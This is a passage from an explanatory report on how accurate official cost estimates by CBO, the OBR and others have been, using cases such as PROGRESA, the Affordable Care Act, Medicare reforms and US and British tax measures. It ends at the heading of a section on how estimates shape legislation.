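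The Urban Institute estimated its staff costs at about $60,000, for some 1,400 hours of work. The panel thought this estimate was probably too low, and it excludes computing and the time needed to plan the test and analyse the results.

### Models against randomised trials

A randomised trial has a control group that shows what happens without the policy, which a national reform lacks. Mexico began its PROGRESA programme, which pays poor families when their children attend school, with a trial in 506 rural villages. Officials chose 320 at random to receive the payments, and the other 186 served as the control group. A modeller can predict the effect of the payments using data from the control villages alone, then compare that prediction with the effect measured in the trial.

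Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, predicted how payments for school attendance would affect families without using data on any family that had received one. They reasoned that a family weighs the payment against the wage the child could earn. Suppose a family has an income of 660 pesos a month, a child who could earn 550, and an offer of 200 if the child attends school. The family has 860 pesos if the child goes to school and 1,210 if the child works. A family with no payment, an income of 860 and a child who could earn 350 faces the same two amounts. The model therefore predicts that the first family, once offered the payment, will behave as the second already does. With income y, wage w, payment τ and s equal to 1 if the child attends school and 0 otherwise, the family's budget is y + w(1 − s) + τs, which equals (y + τ) + (w − τ)(1 − s).

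| Rise in school enrolment (percentage points) | Predicted | Measured in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Boys aged 12–13 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| All boys aged 12–15 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Girls aged 12–13 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Girls aged 14–15 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| All girls aged 12–15 | 8.9 | 11.3 |

The model correctly predicted that girls would respond much more than boys, and its overall figures were fairly close. For boys this was partly luck, because a large underestimate for the younger group offset a large overestimate for the older one. The samples were also small, at 429 boys and 400 girls.

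The method works only where the data contain a matching family. For a payment 50% larger, well over half of the boys had no match. The method also assumes that a child who isn't in school is working. If children can do neither, the two budgets no longer match, and the modeller has to make stronger assumptions about what families want.

Bornhorst (2009), in *How Good Are Ex Ante Program Evaluation Techniques?*, used the same trial to test a microsimulation of families' choices between school and work. The simulated effect tended to be too large, whereas Todd and Wolpin's was mostly too small, but the measured effect fell within Bornhorst's margin of error. *How do ex ante simulations compare with ex post evaluations?*, by Leite, Narayan and Skoufias, used this trial and one of a similar programme in Ecuador, and found that some predictions matched the trials well.

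These results are encouraging, with two reservations. First, economists had published PROGRESA's measured effects by 2000, so the modellers knew the results even though they kept them out of the model. Todd and Wolpin mention a stricter test from the 1970s, in which Daniel McFadden forecast how many people would use San Francisco's BART rail system before it was built and later checked the forecast against actual use. Second, researchers built these models to answer one question about one programme. An official score also depends on the baseline, take-up and how the authorities run the scheme, and a trial of school enrolment doesn't test any of these.

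Few governments will run a randomised trial of a tax code. Economists increasingly combine trials with models, as Todd and Wolpin (2023) describe in *The Best of Both Worlds*. A trial can show whether a model describes behaviour credibly, and the model can then estimate the effects of versions of the policy that nobody tried.

### Grading a whole budget

Forecasts for whole budgets are much easier to check than forecasts for single reforms, because governments publish what they collected and spent. A reviewer still has to decide what counts as an error. Neither CBO nor the OBR tries to predict new policies, so both agencies divide the gap between forecast and outcome into parts. When CBO updates its baseline, it separates changes due to legislation, those due to the economy, and a remainder it calls technical.

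To review its forecast for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) started from its June 2024 projections. It added the effects of laws that Congress had passed since then, using the estimates that CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation had made at the time. The adjusted forecast overestimated the deficit, which was $1.78 trillion, by $214 billion, or 0.7 per cent of GDP. It underestimated revenue by $334 billion and spending by $121 billion, so the two errors partly cancelled. Comparable forecasts since 1985 have missed by an average of 1.1 per cent of GDP, and CBO has overestimated the deficit in about two thirds of the years.

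Tariffs account for more than half of the overestimate. Customs duties brought in $195 billion instead of the projected $76 billion, almost entirely because the administration raised tariffs from February 2025. Without customs duties, the overestimate falls to $95 billion. The headline error depends on whether Congress or the administration changed the policy, because CBO excludes the effects of new laws from its errors but by convention includes those of unusual administrative decisions. CBO's reason is that the effects of such decisions can be hard to separate from other effects.

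Accurate projections of the whole budget are only weak evidence that CBO's cost estimates for individual laws are accurate. A typical error in the total is 1.1 per cent of GDP, now more than $300 billion, which is enough to hide a serious mistake about almost any one law. CBO also uses its own cost estimates to adjust its projections, so any error in those estimates stays in the total. CBO could identify one such error in 2025, when changes to student loans saved $23 billion less than it had estimated a few months earlier.

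The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) covers the British financial year 2024-25. Borrowing was £152 billion. The OBR had forecast £87 billion in March 2024, just before the year began, and £85 billion a year earlier. Spending was £64 billion higher than the March 2024 forecast, which accounts for nearly all of the gap. The OBR attributes about £26 billion of this extra spending to new policy, mostly the bigger departmental budgets announced in autumn 2024, and £18 billion to the economy, mainly higher inflation and interest rates. Another £19 billion falls into a residual category that includes faults in the OBR's models and judgments. The small amount left comes from changes in how official bodies classify spending.

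New policy therefore explains a large part of the forecast error, but not most of it. Some of what the OBR counts as policy was probably a response to an economic surprise. The OBR had underestimated inflation, which it notes had eroded the value of departmental budgets before ministers raised them.

A forecast total can also be accurate because errors in its parts cancel out. Tax receipts in 2024-25 almost exactly matched the OBR's March 2024 forecast. Economic factors, mainly higher earnings, raised receipts by £20 billion more than expected, but other factors, including weak receipts from small companies and the self-employed, lowered them by about the same amount. Similarly, a scenario the OBR published in July 2020, early in the pandemic, came closer to actual 2024-25 borrowing as a share of GDP than either later forecast, although its figures were £216 billion too low for spending and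 £180 billion too low for receipts.

Comparing a forecaster's errors with those of others helps show whether the forecaster was weak or the year was hard to predict. For this comparison, the OBR uses the median of the outside forecasts that the Treasury collects.

| | Outcome | OBR, one year ahead | Outside forecasters, one year ahead | OBR, two years ahead | Outside forecasters, two years ahead |
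|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing, 2024-25 (% of GDP) | 5.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Economic growth, 2024 (%) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Inflation, 2024 (%) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

All the forecasters missed the rise in borrowing by a wide margin, which suggests that it came from surprises no one foresaw. The OBR's error on two-year inflation was its own, since outside forecasters were almost exactly right. The OBR says that it underestimated how long inflation would last after the 2022 energy price shock, and that the timing of the forecasts may also have mattered, because energy prices were moving quickly in early 2023. It has since changed how it models the spread of energy costs to other prices. The outside forecasters' better inflation forecast didn't help them predict borrowing, on which they did slightly worse than the OBR.

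### Should the law require a review of each major reform?

British law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. In the United States, the *CBO Scoring Accountability Act* (2025), a House bill, would go further by requiring reviews of individual laws. Every year for ten years, CBO would have to publish a comparison of each major law's costs and revenue effects with the original estimates and explain any gap of 10 per cent or more on any provision. Federal agencies would have to supply the information it needed. A law would count as major if it changed revenue or mandatory spending by at least 0.25 per cent of GDP, currently about $75 billion a year. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the bill in April 2025, and PolicySoup's page on it still listed it as before the House Budget Committee in September 2026.

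The case for the bill is that nobody is currently required to look back at the estimates for individual laws, even when they turn out badly wrong. In *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO's Estimates*, NTUF, a taxpayers' advocacy group, cites the 2022 electric vehicle credits, whose projected cost rose from about $14 billion to $200 billion or more. It also argues that a faulty estimate affects later ones, because CBO builds each new law's expected effects into the baseline it uses to measure later bills. NTUF says regular reviews would help CBO improve its models, but concedes that they could be difficult because so many things affect a law's cost.

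Elmendorf's main objection, in his 2013 answer, was that nobody can observe the cost of most laws, so a review would compare an old estimate with a new one. The bill's wording obscures this by calling CBO's figures "an estimate" of a law's costs and later "the actual costs". Readers could easily take a gap between two uncertain numbers as proof that the first was wrong.

A second estimate still has some value. CBO has at times declined to update its overall score of the Affordable Care Act. A commentary from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, replied that Congress already bases many of its procedures on CBO's uncertain estimates, and that CBO had regularly updated its estimates for one part of the same law. A second estimate would also draw on years of data that the first one lacked.

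The bill's design is harder to defend. The 10 per cent test applies to every provision of a major law, so CBO would have to explain a $5 million error on a $50 million item even if the law as a whole cost what CBO had predicted. The yearly schedule would take a lot of staff time, judging by the 1,400 hours that the TRIM2 experiment needed for one programme in one year. The bill would also have CBO evaluate its own forecasts.

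The 1991 panel thought that agencies would rightly ignore a demand to check every estimate, so it asked them to set aside part of each modelling contract, perhaps 10 to 15 per cent, for quick checks on the most important estimates. For deeper tests, it wanted agencies to hire a separate organisation and to archive their models and data so that others could rerun them.

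## How accurate have estimates of particular reforms been?

The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Congress passed in March 2010, is one of the best documented cases because the public accounts list its new subsidies separately. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reviewed its estimates of the law in December 2017.

### The Affordable Care Act

The law opened Medicaid to many more low-income adults. It created marketplaces where people without an employer's plan could buy insurance, often with a federal subsidy. It also required most residents to have insurance or pay a penalty, a rule known as the individual mandate. Congress counted on lower Medicare payments and new taxes to cover the cost.

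In its review, CBO checked only the spending it could find in the accounts, which was for people newly eligible for Medicaid and for marketplace subsidies. It couldn't separate the law's effects on Medicare or tax revenue from everything else that changed them. CBO had also predicted that the law as a whole would reduce the deficit, but no record can confirm or refute that.

The March 2010 estimate was 14 per cent too high for 2014 and 2015 together, and 43 per cent too high for 2016. CBO's May 2013 estimate, made shortly before the main provisions took effect, was 14 per cent too low for the first two years and 29 per cent too high for 2016. Three more years of information reduced the size of the error for 2016 but not for 2014 and 2015.

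Three other groups published estimates in 2010: the actuaries who make official projections for Medicare and Medicaid, the research organisation RAND, and the consultancy Lewin Group. CBO's estimates for 2014 and 2015 were much closer to the actual figures than theirs. For 2016, CBO's estimate was about the same as their average, and both were far too high.

Outside reviewers reached similar results. Glied, Arora and Solis-Roman (2015), in *The CBO's Crystal Ball*, found that CBO had overestimated marketplace enrolment by 30 per cent and marketplace costs by 28 per cent, and had underestimated Medicaid enrolment by about 14 per cent. They also worked out what CBO would have predicted if it had known 2014 incomes and health care prices. The error in marketplace enrolment fell to 18 per cent, which suggests that about two fifths of the error came from the economic forecast and the rest from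 other causes, such as wrong assumptions about people's behaviour.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of how many people would have insurance under the Affordable Care Act was nearly right. In 2010 it projected that 92 per cent of people under 65 would be insured in 2016, and a government survey found that 90 per cent were, up from 83 per cent in 2013. The error was proportionally larger for the uninsured, who made up 10 per cent instead of the projected 8. The estimates for each type of coverage were less accurate, as fewer people than expected enrolled through the marketplaces and more enrolled in Medicaid. This matters for the budget because the government pays nearly the whole cost of a person who joins through the Medicaid expansion but usually only part of a marketplace premium.

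Critics focus on Medicaid. In *Shaky Ground*, a paper for the taxpayers' group NTUF, Brady and Sepp report that the expansion cost $68 billion in fiscal 2015, compared with CBO's projection of $42 billion, and that nearly 50 per cent more people enrolled than expected. Glied and colleagues, who compared figures for 2014, also found that enrolment was higher than expected, but by much less, 14 per cent.

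*Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), by OpenTheBooks, a group that campaigns for open public accounts, compares costs from 2014 to 2024 with CBO's 2014 projections. Marketplace subsidies and a small related programme cost $694 billion, against a projected total of nearly $1 trillion. The Medicaid expansion cost $873 billion, against a projected $802 billion. Together they cost roughly an eighth less than projected. The actual Medicaid cost includes the effects of a pandemic law that gave states extra money if they kept people enrolled, which nobody could have foreseen in 2014.

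Mochoruk and Sheiner (2015), in *CBO Scoring of Health Legislation*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, compared CBO's estimates of the Affordable Care Act's coverage provisions for the same years, 2015 to 2019. The January 2015 estimate was $571 billion, about 20 per cent below the March 2010 estimate. OpenTheBooks, however, says CBO underestimated the law's cost by about a trillion dollars, or 123 per cent. It compares CBO's 2010 figure of $788 billion for 2010 to 2019 with a 2012 figure of $1.76 trillion for 2012 to 2022. The main provisions began in 2014, so the earlier period contains six years of full operation and the later one nine. OpenTheBooks mentions this as part of the explanation but still counts the whole difference as CBO's error. The 2010 figure is also net of penalties and other receipts, while the 2012 figure is not.

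CBO attributes most of the gap between its estimates and the outcome to the economy and to how people and employers responded. For example, by April 2014 it had cut its estimate of the price of a mid-level marketplace plan from $5,200 to $4,400 a year, and cheaper plans need smaller subsidies. CBO attributes less of the gap to later laws, court rulings and administrative decisions. The main ruling, by the Supreme Court in 2012, made the Medicaid expansion optional for states. CBO's 2013 estimate already took the ruling into account and was still 29 per cent too high for 2016, so the ruling can't explain most of that year's error.

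The CLASS programme, one part of the law, never started. It was to offer voluntary insurance for long-term care, with people paying premiums for five years before they could claim. In November 2009 CBO estimated that the House version would collect $102 billion in premiums over ten years. The law barred the programme from screening applicants by health, so, as Brady and Sepp point out, young and healthy people would have found cheaper cover elsewhere. In October 2011 the health secretary announced that she saw no workable way to start the programme, and Congress later repealed it. CBO would have been closer to the truth if it had estimated that the programme would fail, but it was scoring a law that required the department to run it.

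### The insurance mandate

CBO expected the individual mandate to bring many healthy people into the marketplaces, but it had little direct evidence when it first modelled the rule. According to a later CBO presentation, it used the experience of Massachusetts, which already had a mandate, and studies of how people respond when states require car insurance or a driving licence. The Obama administration later exempted more people, including some whose insurers had cancelled their old plans. Roll Call's *The Shrinking Obamacare Individual Mandate* (2014) reported that CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) had cut the number of people they expected to pay the penalty in 2016 from 6 million to 4 million.

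Estimates of the effects of repealing the individual mandate changed several times. In December 2016, CBO and JCT estimated that repeal would leave 16 million more people uninsured in 2026. In November 2017, CBO's *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate* put the number at 13 million in 2027. It also estimated that repeal would save the government $338 billion over ten years, because fewer people would receive subsidised insurance. CBO warned that it was revising its methods and that the new ones would probably give smaller effects. It published estimates from the old methods because the revision was unfinished and Congress was already considering changes to the mandate. In December, Congress removed the penalty from 2019 as part of the 2017 tax law.

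CBO had estimated that repealing the individual mandate would leave 13 million fewer people insured in 2027, and its estimate of the savings relied on that figure. The actuaries for Medicare and Medicaid soon published a lower estimate of the lost coverage, according to the Washington Examiner's *CMS actuaries break with CBO*. In May 2018, six months after its original estimate, CBO cut its own figure by about a third, to 8.5 million, as reported in HealthExec's *Individual mandate repeal won’t be as bad for insurance coverage*.

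CBO analysts Hong and Hopkins (2026) write in *The role of nonfinancial factors* that people responded much less to the penalty than CBO had projected. They estimate that the mandate raised take-up by less than one percentage point. For comparison, 13 million people are nearly 5 per cent of the population under 65, although the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. Research they cite suggests that people gave more weight to a premium due now than to a possible penalty on next year's tax bill. Only a few people bought insurance simply because the law required it.

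CBO also changed its model. The new version, HISIM2, has a constant for each type of insurance, which it adds to that insurance's value for a household. The constant represents everything the model leaves out, such as how easy it is to enrol, whether people have heard of the scheme and how they feel about it. Analysts calibrate the constants to actual enrolment. Hong and Hopkins explain that without them, the model would exaggerate the importance of money.

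For future years there is no enrolment to match, so analysts adjust the constants using research. When larger marketplace subsidies were due to expire after 2025, the model predicted that higher premiums would lead some people to leave the marketplace. Analysts also lowered the marketplace constant permanently, because fewer people would have a plan with no premium, and raised it temporarily, because some people keep a plan out of habit. These adjustments are judgments, and other analysts could reasonably make different ones.

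CBO's *Federal Subsidies for Health Insurance Coverage for People Under Age 65* (2019) found that actual spending in 2018 was generally close to the projections of September 2017. The largest error was a $15 billion overestimate for Medicaid, or 5 per cent. However, these projections came from the older model, and they looked only a year ahead for programmes that had been running for four years, which was much easier than predicting 2016 from 2010.

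### Medicare reforms that saved more than expected

Other critics say CBO is too cautious about projecting savings. In a 2010 study for the Commonwealth Fund, a foundation that pays for health research, Jon Gabel concluded that CBO had substantially underestimated the savings from three Medicare reforms. He attributed this partly to CBO's demand for strong evidence that a measure has saved money before, which few big reforms have. Mochoruk and Sheiner reviewed the same three reforms, the Affordable Care Act and a fifth reform from 1988. In four of the five cases, spending was well below CBO's projection, though they doubt that the reforms account for the whole difference.

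The oldest case is Medicare's 1983 change to hospital payment. Medicare had paid hospitals for each day of a patient's stay and the cost of that day's care, and it switched to a flat sum for each admission, set by diagnosis. Congress meant the change to leave total spending as it was, but from 1983 to 1986 Medicare spent almost 3 per cent less than the baseline.

CBO had correctly expected hospital stays to get shorter, and their length fell by 8.2 per cent in the first year. But it thought that hospitals would make up for this by admitting more patients. It had good evidence for this, because hospitals in New Jersey had done so under a similar scheme. Instead, the admission rate among Medicare patients dropped by 3 per cent in 1984 and 8 per cent in 1985, after rising by 2.9 per cent a year for 18 years. Admissions also fell among younger people, probably because surgeons could now do operations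 such as cataract removal without keeping the patient overnight. Medicare's new review boards also refused to pay for some inpatient operations. Bruce Vladeck, a health policy expert, thought that many hospital managers had panicked and turned away patients who would have been profitable.

The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 was expected to cut Medicare spending by $112 billion over five years. At the time, CBO projected Medicare spending of $210 billion in 1999. By July 1999 it expected $188 billion, about 10 per cent less. The $22 billion gap was larger than the $16 billion the Act was supposed to save that year.

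CBO attributed most of the gap to an anti-fraud campaign that was not part of the Act. It accepted that one provision, a temporary limit on home care payments, had saved more than CBO predicted. The law capped each agency's average payment per patient, but many agencies thought it capped the payment for every patient and cut back more than they had to. A simulation of the rules as written would not have included this misunderstanding.

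The Medicare drug benefit of 2003 cost about 35 per cent less than estimated. CBO had assumed that 87 per cent of Medicare members would enrol, but by 2012 only 73 per cent had, and Mochoruk and Sheiner attribute about half the error to this. Growth in drug spending per person, after inflation, also slowed from 8 per cent a year between 2000 and 2005 to 3 per cent in 2006 and 2007, as patents on widely sold medicines expired and fewer expensive new ones arrived.

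Brady and Sepp add a third reason, competition among the private insurers that run the benefit. Mochoruk and Sheiner found little evidence that competition mattered much, since enrolment and drug prices could explain most or all of the gap. Their reading seems stronger, because drug spending slowed across the whole country and not only in Medicare. They also point out that some of the "savings" came from helping fewer people, because fewer enrolled.

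Medicare's chief actuary, Richard Foster, had estimated that the same law would cost $530 billion over ten years, compared with CBO's $395 billion. Brady and Sepp write that officials pressed him to keep his estimate quiet until after the vote. CBO's number turned out to be too high, so Foster's was even less accurate. But nobody knew that at the time, so members of Congress still had good reason to want to see his estimate.

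In all these cases, when spending falls below the projection after a reform, it is hard to tell whether the reform saved more than expected or spending would have slowed anyway. Mochoruk and Sheiner suspect that the baseline was often too high. Congress tends to act on health costs after they have risen unusually fast, and fast growth tends to return to normal by itself. If the baseline assumes that the fast growth will continue, almost any reform will appear to save more than estimated.

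In a few cases, the evidence does link lower spending to the reform. The Affordable Care Act penalised hospitals when too many patients had to return within 30 days. Return rates fell sharply after the penalty began. A 2014 study cited by Mochoruk and Sheiner put the savings that year at about $1 billion, more than three times CBO's 2010 estimate. Mochoruk and Sheiner found no convincing explanation for most of the unexpected slowdown in Medicare spending after 2010.

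### Health reforms that cost more

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 protected older people from very large medical bills and added some cover for medicines. In June 1988 CBO put the cost at $30.8 billion over five years. By September 1989 the estimate had risen to $48 billion, and the part for medicines had more than doubled, from $5.7 billion to $11.8 billion.

Old data caused much of this. The latest survey of drug spending dated from 1980, and CBO assumed that spending per person had grown by 10 per cent a year since then. A 1987 survey showed that it had grown by 14 per cent a year. Over seven years, that difference makes the estimate of spending per person about 22 per cent too low, before any assumptions about the reform itself. Congress repealed the Act in November 1989, so there is no final cost to compare with either estimate.

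Brady and Sepp's most extreme example is a Medicaid payment to hospitals that treat many poor patients. In 1987 a House committee, using CBO's baseline, expected it to cost $1 billion in 1992, but it cost $17 billion. The estimate was wrong mainly because state finance officials reacted to the offer of federal matching money much more strongly than anyone had assumed. The federal government had agreed to match much of whatever the states paid these hospitals, and states found ways to raise their share from the hospitals themselves. Congress then limited the payments.

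### Tax laws and tax credits

JCT's estimate of the 2017 tax law is the best-known American tax estimate of recent years and one of the hardest to check. It put lost revenue and other costs at about $1.46 trillion over ten years. The law changed the taxation of companies, individuals, foreign profits and estates all at once, and CBO built these changes into its overall projections, which makes their effects hard to separate from other influences. Corporate tax receipts fell from $297 billion in fiscal 2017 to $205 billion in 2018, then rose to $425 billion in 2022. Neither change measures the law's effect, though opponents can cite the fall and supporters the rise. The pandemic, inflation and high profits all came between 2018 and 2022.

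The score also assumed that most of the cuts for individuals would end after 2025, as the law then stated. Congress extended them in 2025, so the last two years of the ten-year score will not match the law that JCT scored. CBO has publicly made a large revision to its estimate for only one provision, the mandate penalty, where the score had overstated the savings.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 included tax credits for wind and solar power, batteries, electric cars and similar investments. OpenTheBooks puts the original estimate for the law's energy measures at about $400 billion and a 2024 update for the credits at about $786 billion. CBO had expected the whole law to cut deficits by $238 billion, but OpenTheBooks reports that the 2024 figures imply an increase of $300 billion. It gives the new period as 2024 to 2044, which is probably a misprint for a ten-year window. Even a ten-year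 window would cover different years from the original estimate, including more of those when the credits would be fully in use.

The difference in dates explains only part of the rise. The credits had no overall limit, so their cost depended on how many companies and car buyers qualified. For the electric car credits that NTUF has singled out, CBO attributed part of the increase to stricter emission standards, which the administration proposed after the law passed and which would have made carmakers sell more electric cars. The original estimate left these out because scorers are required to work from the law as it stands. Congress ended many of the credits early in 2025, so their full ten-year cost will never be known.

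The Employee Retention Credit of March 2020 rewarded employers who kept staff on during the pandemic. JCT estimated that the original credit would cost about $55 billion, but by 2023 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had paid out about $230 billion. Much of this gap is due to changes the estimate did not cover. Congress extended the credit twice and raised the maximum from $5,000 per worker for 2020 to $7,000 per worker per quarter in 2021.

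The credit's design also raised its cost in ways that are harder to estimate. Employers could claim it years later by amending their tax returns, and an industry of advisers advertised help with claims in return for a share of the refund. In September 2023 the IRS stopped processing new claims because so many looked improper. A model based on the number of firms that lost business in 2020 cannot reliably predict how many other firms will claim that they did.

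### Britain's disability benefit and tax compliance measures

In June 2010 the British government announced a new medical test for Disability Living Allowance, which helps disabled people with the extra costs of daily life. It expected the test to cut spending on working-age claimants by about a fifth, saving more than £1 billion a year by 2014-15. The reform became a new benefit, the Personal Independence Payment, which opened to new claims in 2013. In 2019 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) concluded that the change had raised spending.

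Officials had assumed that a stricter test would turn more people down, but more people qualified than they expected, and for larger payments. The reassessment of existing claimants also ran years late, which delayed any savings from those who would lose the benefit. The OBR could compare the new benefit's cost only with an estimate of what the old one would have cost by then.

The OBR has a much fuller record for measures against tax avoidance and evasion. Governments like these measures because they appear to raise money without raising tax rates. The OBR's *Evaluation of HMRC anti-avoidance and operational measures* examined 19 of them, announced between 2012 and 2016, in six groups. In five groups, the measures raised between 15 and 65 per cent less than HMRC, the tax authority, had estimated. The exception was a measure against a way of avoiding stamp tax in company takeovers, which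 raised much more than expected in its first two years.

The reasons for the errors varied. For an agreement with Switzerland about money that British taxpayers held there, officials had probably overestimated how much untaxed money there was to collect. For measures on employment agencies and partnerships, they had probably underestimated the amount at stake, but they had probably also underestimated how quickly people would find another way to avoid the tax. Measures that relied on new staff or new procedures at HMRC often took longer than planned to work fully. The OBR looked for a single cause it could correct for in future and didn't find one.

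Governments have continued to announce tax compliance measures since 2016, and the official estimates of their yield still depend heavily on judgment. The OBR's *Estimating the yield from tax compliance policies*, published in October 2025, describes a new check on these estimates. As well as examining each measure separately, the OBR now adds the measures up to see what they imply for the tax gap, the difference between the tax that people and companies owe in theory and what HMRC collects. Measures announced since March 2023 would together reduce the gap by 0.4 percentage points by 2029-30. HMRC's earlier figures showed the gap falling slightly, but its latest figures show it has been flat since 2017-18, so the OBR thinks the reduction looks harder to achieve than it did in March 2025.

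The article reports no outcomes for individual measures, so it doesn't show whether recent estimates have been too high. The check also depends on a baseline that is a target. HMRC is supposed to raise £46.3 billion from its ordinary compliance work in 2029-30, up 42 per cent from £32.6 billion in 2023-24. More than half of the increase comes from a larger number of taxpayers, which HMRC plans to handle by raising productivity instead of adding staff. If productivity rises less than planned, the gap will widen even if every new measure raises as much as forecast.

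Hiring is already delayed. The November 2025 Budget included new compliance measures expected to raise £2.6 billion by 2030-31. That day, TaxWatch's *New £2.6bn tax compliance crackdown can’t work* (2025) reported that 26 of 6,700 promised compliance and debt staff were in post. TaxWatch is a campaign group that wants HMRC to use its existing powers more. Early revenue from extra American enforcement was also low. OpenTheBooks notes that by the end of fiscal 2024 the IRS had collected $1.3 billion through extra enforcement under the 2022 Act and had spent slightly more than that on hiring about 4,000 people. New inspectors need training and cases take years, so two years is too short a period to judge the ten-year estimate.

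### What the errors have in common

The table gives the main cases. Where the later figure is a fresh estimate and not a record of what happened, it says so.

| Reform | Official prediction | Later figure | Main reasons for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, subsidies in 2014-15 | CBO's 2010 estimate | Estimate was 14% too high | Incomes, premiums, fewer marketplace customers |
| Affordable Care Act, subsidies in 2016 | CBO's 2010 estimate | Estimate was 43% too high | As above, plus states that refused to expand Medicaid |
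| Affordable Care Act, people under 65 insured in 2016 | 92% | 90% | Too many expected in marketplaces, too few in Medicaid |
| End of the mandate penalty, extra uninsured in 2027 | 13 million | 8.5 million (new estimate) | Weak response to the penalty |
| CLASS premiums over ten years | $102bn | None | Programme never opened |
| Medicare hospital payment reform, 1983-86 | No change in spending | Almost 3% lower | Admissions fell instead of rising |
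| Medicare after the Balanced Budget Act, 1999 | $210bn | $188bn | Action against fraud, overcautious care agencies |
| Medicare drug benefit | 87% enrolled | 73% enrolled, spending about 35% lower | Low take-up, slower growth in drug costs |
| Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, 1989-93 | $30.8bn | $48bn (new estimate, then repealed) | Old survey data |
| Medicaid payments to hospitals with many poor patients, 1992 | $1bn | $17bn | No cap on matching money |
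| 2017 tax law, ten-year cost | $1.46tn | No separate record | Later events hide the effect |
| Inflation Reduction Act energy credits | About $400bn | About $786bn (new estimate, later years) | No cap, new emission standards |
| Employee Retention Credit | About $55bn | About $230bn paid by 2023 | Two extensions, late and improper claims |
| Personal Independence Payment | About 20% saving | Spending rose | More and larger awards, delays |
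| 19 British tax compliance measures | HMRC's certified estimates | Five of six groups 15-65% short | New avoidance routes, poor data, delays |

Many of the large errors were in predicting how many people or organisations would take part, especially in new programmes. Financial incentives alone are a poor guide to participation. Hong and Hopkins point out that if only money mattered, nearly everyone eligible would take free insurance, but many don't.

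Georgia's state government made a similar mistake when it opened Medicaid to more adults in July 2023, on condition that they worked or did other approved activities. It expected 25,000 people to enrol in the first year, but only 4,300 did. The state agency blamed some of the shortfall on paperwork. CBO included such effects in its estimate for the national work requirements that Congress passed in 2025. It expects 2.9 million people to lose Medicaid in 2034 because they neither meet the requirements nor qualify for an exemption, and another 2.8 million to lose it even though they do one or the other. The evidence behind this forecast comes from only two states, Arkansas and Georgia. The requirements are due to begin by 2027, so outsiders will be able to compare the forecast with early enrolment.

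The direction of the error seems to depend on who makes the claims. Officials mostly overestimated how many people would join when individuals had to choose, sign up and usually pay a premium, as with the marketplaces, the drug benefit and CLASS. They underestimated how much would be claimed when states or businesses could increase their own claims on an open-ended offer, as with the hospital payments and the energy and retention credits. This pattern is only suggestive because it comes from a handful of well-known cases, and it has exceptions. More people than expected joined the Medicaid expansion and qualified for Britain's disability benefit, neither of which charges most claimants anything.

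When a reform is delayed, its costs and savings usually arrive later than forecast, so a new benefit looks cheap in its first years and a savings measure looks like a failure.

The cases here don't fit well with OpenTheBooks' belief that CBO has underestimated the cost of Democratic programmes and overestimated the damage from Republican tax cuts. CBO overestimated the cost of both the Republican drug benefit of 2003 and the Democrats' health insurance subsidies of 2010. It underestimated the cost of the Democrats' energy credits and overestimated the savings from the Republican measure that ended the mandate penalty. OpenTheBooks calls CBO's routine forecasts generally accurate. It reports that errors in revenue projections from 1983 to 2024 averaged 6 per cent and went in both directions about equally often, and that CBO and the White House budget office had similar error rates.

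CBO's projections of total spending for the coming year were too high about three quarters of the time between 1993 and 2024. Mochoruk and Sheiner find it unsurprising that a forecaster would overestimate health costs during a long period of slowing growth. If growth had been speeding up, a forecaster with the same methods would probably have underestimated them, as CBO did with drug costs in the 1980s.

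The critics have a strong case on some points. Brady and Sepp, who say they do not aim to disparage CBO and consider its work often excellent, want outside experts to examine its major estimates. Their case is supported by CLASS, which senators and others could see was likely to fail before the vote. It is also supported by the mandate, whose effect Medicare's actuaries expected to be smaller than CBO estimated, as CBO's own work in progress also suggested. Among the defenders, Glied and colleagues judge the forecast for the Affordable Care Act reasonably accurate, given the many unforeseen events that affected it. That is fair when CBO is compared with other forecasters, but a finance minister relying on the forecast would have had to plan for 2016 with a subsidy estimate 43 per cent too high.

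Lists of errors like these also exaggerate how often estimates fail, because people study the reforms that went wrong. The OBR chose most of its 19 measures because it already knew that the estimates had proved inaccurate, and five of the six groups fell short. When it combined them with others it had evaluated, more than 80 in all, about as many had raised more than expected as had raised less. The OBR's *Anti-avoidance costings* explains that each estimate is meant to have an even chance of being too high or too low, so this is roughly what should happen. Shortfalls outnumbered successes only among the measures with the largest expected yield, which are also the ones that matter most to a budget.

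American critics choose their cases in a similar way. OpenTheBooks examined only four laws, including the 2009 stimulus, although CBO scores hundreds of bills each year. CBO first put the cost of the stimulus at $787 billion and in 2015 at nearly $840 billion, about 7 per cent more. OpenTheBooks highlights one component, a $25 weekly addition to unemployment benefit, whose estimated cost rose by 63 per cent, from $39.2 billion to $64 billion. The recession left more people out of work than forecasters had expected. OpenTheBooks' criticism of the estimate for the 2021 child tax credit is weaker still, because it compares the cost of the original credit with a later estimate for extending it, which is a different policy.

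Unbiased estimates can also look biased because Congress chooses which bills to pass. Suppose that ten bills would each cost $100 billion, and that analysts estimate five at $80 billion and five at $120 billion (invented figures). The errors cancel out, but if Congress passes only the bills with estimates below $100 billion, every resulting law will cost 25 per cent more than its estimate. Committees add to this effect when they rewrite bills until the estimate fits a limit. Other errors can outweigh it. The estimate for the drug benefit was $395 billion, just under Congress's $400 billion limit, but the programme cost far less than expected.

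## How strongly do official estimates shape what governments do?

Congressional committees often decide what a bill may cost before they decide what it will do. The best evidence of this comes from interviews with 137 congressional staff, most of them lawyers who draft legislation. Two law professors, Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman, conducted the interviews in 2011 and 2012 to find out whether Congress writes laws the way courts assume.

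### What the drafters said

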